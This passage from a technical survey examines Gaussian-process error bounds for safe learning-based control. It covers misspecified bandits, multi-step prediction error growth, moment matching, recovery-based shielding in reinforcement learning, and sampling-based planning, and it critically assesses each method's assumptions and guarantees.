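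Capone and colleagues see no direct counterpart of their method for a fixed function with a bounded norm, which they count in favour of the Bayesian view. A 2019 search algorithm by Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause does work with a fixed function, gradually shortening the length scale and raising B until f satisfies the assumptions. But Tokmak and colleagues note that the user does not know when this happens, so the algorithm cannot guarantee safety during the search.

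### Functions that are only close to the assumed space

*Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) allows f to lie outside the RKHS as long as some function g with RKHS norm at most B stays within ε of f everywhere. This covers functions with corners, such as |x|. On a bounded region with a squared-exponential kernel, it covers every continuous function for any ε above zero, if B is large enough. The user now has to choose both B and ε, and a smaller ε may require a much larger B.

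The gap between f and g acts like an extra measurement error of at most ε that does not average out. It can shift the prediction by at most εΣ|wᵢ|, by the argument for bounded noise. Bogunovic and Krause use the looser limit

ε√(n/λ) σ(x),

which they add to the usual bound for g. A bound for f itself needs a further ε. In the noisy version of the worked example, with ε = 0.05, the first limit at x = 1 is 0.04 and the second is 0.61.

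The user does not need to know ε if the search only has to find a good input. Bogunovic and Krause give an algorithm that works in rounds of doubling length. In each round it measures where σ(x) is largest, then discards every input whose upper bound is below the best lower bound. It computes these bounds as if ε were zero, so they may be wrong and the best input may be discarded, but a nearly optimal one always remains. After T steps, the misfit adds at most order εT√γ_T to the total shortfall, up to logarithmic factors, where γ_T is the maximum information gain. No algorithm can avoid a loss of order εT in general. In the same year, Camilleri, Jamieson and Katz-Samuels reached the same dependence on ε with a different estimator.

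These guarantees limit the total loss but not the value of f at each input the algorithm tries. Fiedler and colleagues therefore consider such methods unsuitable for safe optimisation, where trying a single input at which f is below the threshold can damage the machine.

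## From error at one step to the safety of a controlled system

A controller that plans ahead uses its model to predict the next state, then feeds that prediction back into the model to predict the state after it, and so on. A bound on f(x) − μ(x) limits the error of one prediction, but whether a robot hits a wall within the next 50 steps depends on how the errors of all 50 predictions combine.

### How the error grows from step to step

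Let the real system move from state xₜ to xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ), and let the model predict x̂ₜ₊₁ = μ(x̂ₜ) from the same starting state. The controller computes its inputs from the state, so f already includes them. Suppose that |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ η everywhere and that f has Lipschitz constant L. Then

|xₜ₊₁ − x̂ₜ₊₁| ≤ |f(xₜ) − f(x̂ₜ)| + |f(x̂ₜ) − μ(x̂ₜ)| ≤ L|xₜ − x̂ₜ| + η.

Each step multiplies the existing gap by at most L and adds at most η. The gap starts at zero, so after N steps it is at most

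η(1 + L + … + Lᴺ⁻¹) = η(Lᴺ − 1)/(L − 1),

or Nη if L = 1. With η = 0.01 and N = 50, the bound is about 11.6 for L = 1.1 and about 0.1 for L = 0.9. It is also the best possible bound from η and L alone, because the error reaches it when μ(x) = Lx and f(x) = Lx + η.

For L below 1, the error never exceeds η/(1 − L), however long the prediction runs. For L above 1, a more accurate model adds only a few steps to how far ahead the controller can plan. If the controller can tolerate an error of 0.5 and L = 1.1, halving η from 0.01 to 0.005 lets it plan 25 steps ahead instead of 18.

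The bound η has to be uniform, because the predicted states depend on the data.

### How feedback limits the growth

A controller can change L. Suppose the next state is 1.1x + u, where u is the control input. With u = 0, L = 1.1. With u = −0.2x, the next state is 0.9x, so L = 0.9 and the 50-step bound falls from 11.6 to 0.1 without any improvement in the model. Getting this smaller bound requires computing L for the system and controller together. Adding their separate Lipschitz constants, 1.1 and 0.2, gives L = 1.3 and a useless bound of about 16,600.

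Sangeerth, Ghosh and Jagtap (2026), in *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization*, design a controller that makes trajectories converge in continuous time, the counterpart of L below 1. The controller cancels the predicted motion of the system and adds a pull towards a point inside the safe set, leaving only the modelling error e(x) uncancelled. Between two trajectories under the same external command, this error differs by e(x) − e(x'), so the proof needs a limit on the slope of e as well as on its size. Both limits follow from a known norm bound B. The slope of e is at most β times the posterior standard deviation of the slope of f, with the same β as in the bound on e itself. If the pull is strong enough relative to these limits, the distance between any two such trajectories shrinks exponentially.

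In the paper's two simulations, each with 1,500 noisy measurements, the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 99.8%. The bounds on e and its slope also held in all 200 repetitions with fresh data. However, the values of B came from the simulation model, which an engineer with a real machine would not have. The method also requires at least as many control inputs as state variables, which rules out systems such as a pole balanced on a cart, which has four state variables and one motor.

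Lederer and colleagues applied their 2019 bound to a simulated robot arm. They proved that a controller based on the learned model makes the arm's state converge to a small region of the state space. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps decreasing until the system reaches that region. In the simplest case, the controller reduces the distance d from the target at a rate kd, while the modelling error can increase it at a rate of at most η. The distance then shrinks whenever d exceeds η/k. With η = 0.5 and k = 5, the system ends up within 0.1 of the target. For the robot arm, the guarantee assumes that the unknown dynamics are a draw from the Gaussian process prior.

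### Moment matching propagates the spread of the model

Many planning methods propagate a variance instead of an error bound. They start with a normal distribution for the current state and pass it through the Gaussian process. The resulting distribution usually has no simple formula, so moment matching replaces it with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance, then repeats the procedure for the next step.

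Suppose the model predicts μ(x) = Lx with the same posterior variance s² at every input. The variance of the predicted state then follows

vₜ₊₁ = L²vₜ + s²,

which gives s²(L²ᴺ − 1)/(L² − 1) after N steps. The table compares its square root with the real error when f(x) is always one standard deviation above μ(x), for s = 0.01 and N = 50.

| L | Real error | Moment-matched standard deviation | Ratio |
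|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.023 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.071 | 7.1 |
| 1.1 | 11.6 | 2.56 | 4.5 |

An error of one standard deviation is unremarkable at a single step, but after 50 steps it grows to four to seven standard deviations, because the recursion adds s² at every step as if the modelling error were independent noise. In fact, if the function lies above the prediction in some region, it lies above it every time the system passes through that region. The Gaussian process posterior includes correlations between errors at nearby inputs, but this recursion discards them.

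### A shield for a learning agent

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses moment matching to protect a system while an agent learns to control it by trial and error. A shield checks every action the agent proposes. It relies on a simple backup controller and an invariant set, which is a set of safe states that the system never leaves while the backup controller is running.

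1. The shield predicts the state after the proposed action, and then the following states with the backup controller in charge, up to a fixed number of steps.
2. Around each predicted state, it computes an ellipsoid meant to contain the real state with probability 1 − εₜ.
3. If every ellipsoid lies inside the safe set and the last one also lies inside the invariant set, the agent may act. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

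A state that passes this check should be recoverable, meaning that the backup controller can bring the system back from it safely.

The safety proof has two parts. The first shows that if the system starts in the invariant set, and if every state that passes the check really is recoverable with probability at least 1 − εₜ, then the system stays safe throughout the run with probability at least 1 − Σεₜ. This is an application of the union bound and does not involve the Gaussian process. For 200 steps with εₜ = 0.0001, it gives 98%. (The paper states εₜ = 0.00001, but its 98% guarantee for a 200-step task matches 0.0001.)

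The second part has to show that the check identifies recoverable states correctly, and it does so under three assumptions:

- The system and the backup controller are Lipschitz continuous.
- The model is well calibrated. With probability at least 1 − δ, there is a number β such that the real next state differs from the predicted mean by at most β times the summed variances of the state variables.
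- The distributions of the predicted states are close enough to normal that skewness and other higher-order terms can be ignored.

Goodall and Belardinelli also assume that the user already has the backup controller and its invariant set.

### What the calibration assumption leaves open

The calibration assumption is that the error obeys a bound much like the βσ(x) bound proved in earlier sections, but with variances in place of standard deviations. Goodall and Belardinelli say Gaussian processes typically satisfy it under the usual regularity conditions, which include a correct prior or a known norm bound. The basic theorems cover exact Gaussian processes with fixed kernels, whereas the shield uses a sparse approximation and fits its kernel to the data.

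Requiring that some β exists is also weak, because a large enough β always exists if the errors are bounded and the variances stay above some positive number. The shield never uses β, and its ellipsoids have a fixed radius, which is 3.72 standard deviations for εₜ = 0.0001. In the worked example with two exact measurements, the function of norm 5 satisfies |f(1) − μ(1)| ≤ 5σ(1), but f(1) lies well outside the interval of 3.72 standard deviations around μ(1). The check is reliable only if the real errors fit inside the ellipsoids, which the assumption as stated does not ensure.

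The radius is also too small to cover several state variables at once. It comes from the one-dimensional normal distribution, where 0.01% of the probability lies beyond it on one side. In four dimensions, an ellipsoid of that radius contains a normally distributed state with a probability of only 99.2%.

The assumption of normality matters most in the tails. Suppose the current state has a standard normal distribution and the next state is its square. The next state then has mean 1 and variance 2. A normal variable with the same mean and variance exceeds 6.26 with a probability of 0.01%, but the real probability is 1.2%, over a hundred times higher. Goodall and Belardinelli report that the predicted states broadly followed normal distributions in most of their environments, but a broad match is little evidence that a normal distribution is accurate for events with a probability of one in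 10,000.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also calls its model well calibrated, but proves this from a known norm bound B, using Chowdhury and Gopalan's formula for β. Its users have to supply B, whereas users of the shield have to assume that the model is well calibrated.

### The shield's results and its early violations

Goodall and Belardinelli compared the shield with two learning methods, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, which limit the expected amount of constraint violation but do not check individual actions. The table gives the average return at the end of training for five of the ten tasks, with the measured probability of staying safe in brackets. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

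| Task | Shield | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | Guarantee for the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 200 (100%) | 200 (100%) | 188 (91%) | 98% |
| Same, moving at a target speed | 31 (100%) | 152 (98%) | 171 (81%) | 98% |
| Drive a weak car up a hill | 91 (100%) | −30 (99.5%) | 73 (88%) | 90% |
| Reach a target past an obstacle | 23 (100%) | 15 (94%) | 34 (0%) | 98% |
| Keep a hopping robot upright | 1,000 (100%) | 1,005 (98%) | 624 (0%) | 90% |

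By the end of training, the shielded agent was safe in all ten tasks. In some tasks, shielding greatly reduced performance, as the second row shows. In the hopping task, the shield replaced the agent's action with the backup controller's at every step, so the backup controller produced the entire return.

The comparison is not quite fair to CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, because they start without a backup controller or an invariant set. Two older shielding methods were also safe in every task, but they required an exact model of the dynamics.

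Early in training, the shielded agent violated the safety limits for a time, which Goodall and Belardinelli attribute to imperfect calibration. The violations do not contradict the theorem, since its calibration assumption was false at that stage. But an agent most needs a shield when it is untrained, and the check does not test whether the model is calibrated yet.

A user could let the backup controller collect the first data, because its safety inside the invariant set does not depend on the Gaussian process. The shield could take over once the Gaussian process's errors on held-out data fit inside the ellipsoids. However, the test would cover only states and actions that the backup controller had produced, while the agent will try other actions and reach other states.

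### How the choice of bound affects a controller

With a proven bound, the practical question is how much freedom it leaves the controller. Teutsch and colleagues tested this on a one-dimensional system, using a benchmark from Lahr and colleagues. The next state is

0.5x + u − 1 + f(x), with f(x) = exp(−x²) sin(10x).

The controller knows everything except f, and its input u must lie between −2.05 and 2.05. For safety, the next state must be at least 0.05x. Among the safe inputs, the controller looks for the one with the lowest cost, which is the square of the next state plus u². To be safe despite the modelling error, it replaces f(x) with the lower limit μ(x) − η(x), where η(x) is the error bound. The input then has to satisfy

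u ≥ 1 − 0.45x − μ(x) + η(x).

A wider bound therefore requires a larger input. The table shows this at x = 0, where f is zero, assuming the prediction is also zero.

| Error bound at x = 0 | Smallest allowed input | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| 1.05 | 2.05 | 5.31 |
| More than 1.05 | None | – |

In the last row, safe inputs exist but the controller cannot identify any of them. Such a state is infeasible for the controller.

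Teutsch and colleagues measured the share of feasible states among 1,000 test points between −2 and 2 as the number of measurements grew to 1,000. The Abbasi-Yadkori bound gave the smallest share. The second bound of Fiedler and colleagues and the split bound of Teutsch and colleagues gave much larger shares, even with little data. The Fiedler bound led by less than 1.1% at first, but it soon fell behind because of the √n in its noise term. After 1,000 measurements, the split bound had the largest share and the lowest costs, close to those of a controller that uses the exact f.

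The differences were far larger when the noise followed a skewed chi-squared distribution. With the bound for sub-exponential noise, 71.6% of the states were feasible after 1,000 measurements. With the bound that uses only the noise variance, and with Chowdhury and Gopalan's bound from 2019, no state was ever feasible. With the truncation bound, some states were feasible at first, but the share fell to zero after about 50 measurements.

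These shares are too favourable, because the experiments assumed B = 1 and the true norm is larger. The function is about 0.976 at x = 0.157 and −0.976 at x = −0.157. For any squared-exponential kernel of amplitude 1, these two values alone imply a norm of at least 1.38, and for the kernel in the experiment the norm is about 2.4. The computed bounds are therefore not guaranteed to hold for this function. A valid B would widen all the bounds and leave fewer feasible states, but it would probably not change the ranking of the bounds.

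### Planning several steps ahead with a proven bound

*Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* combines a proven bound with multi-step planning. At each step, the controller computes a set that must contain the real state. The set grows to allow for the error from linearising the known part of the model, the Lipschitz constant of the unknown part, and the error bound of the Gaussian process. Every set has to satisfy the safety limits, and the last has to lie in a region that a backup controller can keep safe. The controller uses the recursion from the start of this section, with sets in place of single distances.

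The paper's main contribution is speed. Fitting an exact Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of measurements. The new method replaces the kernel with a fixed number of sine and cosine waves, so the computing time hardly depends on the amount of data. It also adds terms to the error bound to cover the approximation error, so the method can be used with a safety guarantee.

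In a simulated pendulum task, the method explored about as well as an exact Gaussian process and stayed within the safety limits. The controller planned four steps ahead, each 0.05 seconds long, so errors had little time to grow. With a failure rate of 5% for each of the two state variables, the guarantee holds for the whole run with 90% probability. This guarantee assumes a backup controller and a known bound B on the norm. The researchers set B to 20 after estimating the norm from noise-free samples of the model's mismatch, but such samples can only give a lower limit on the norm.

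### Planning with sampled functions

A planner can also draw complete functions from the Gaussian process and simulate the controller on each one. Unlike moment matching, this makes errors persist from step to step, as real ones do, because a sampled function gives the same value every time the simulation returns to an input.

Vignola and colleagues accept a policy only if its expected total constraint violation stays below a limit, minus a safety margin, on every sampled function. Their proof requires at least one sampled function to be within ζ of the real one everywhere. With a norm bound of B = 5 and one state variable, meeting this requirement with 99% confidence takes at least 1.2 million samples, before counting the extra samples needed for a small ζ. With four state variables, it takes more than 10²². They acknowledge that the number can be large and report that far fewer samples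 were enough in practice, but the guarantee does not cover those smaller numbers.

Their safety margin grows with the square of the number of steps T, not exponentially. For one state variable it is

ζT²C/s,

where C is the largest cost of a single step and s is the standard deviation of the random disturbances. The disturbances blur the next state, so a small difference between two functions barely changes its distribution. With T = 50, C = 1 and s = 0.1, keeping the margin to a tenth of the largest possible total cost requires ζ = 0.0002. The argument needs normally distributed disturbances, and it limits the expected cost and not the state at each step. Vignola and colleagues note that for general sub-Gaussian disturbances, the amount of data their method needs would grow exponentially with T, at a rate set by the Lipschitz constants.

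In simulations of a pendulum and a cart-pole, the method met the safety constraint in every training episode, while a version that checked only the posterior mean did not. A test on a real remote-controlled race car used an ensemble of neural networks in place of the Gaussian process. The method kept collisions within the limit in three runs, but the theorem does not apply to the ensemble.

In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) avoid step-by-step prediction. They tune two settings of a controller that balances a real pendulum on a rotating arm, and model how each setting affects the reward and the safety limits over a complete run. Each evaluation of the unknown function is a whole experiment, so no error accumulates between steps. The bounds on the function at every setting are the lowest and highest values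 among many random functions that fit the data.

This assumes that the real function and the random ones are independent draws from the same distribution, instead of requiring B or L. The user specifies that distribution by choosing basis functions and random coefficients. None of the 20 experiments was unsafe, but the theorem allows each a 10% chance of failure, so the union bound gives no guarantee that all 20 will be safe. Tokmak and colleagues leave the effect of a wrongly chosen distribution to future work.
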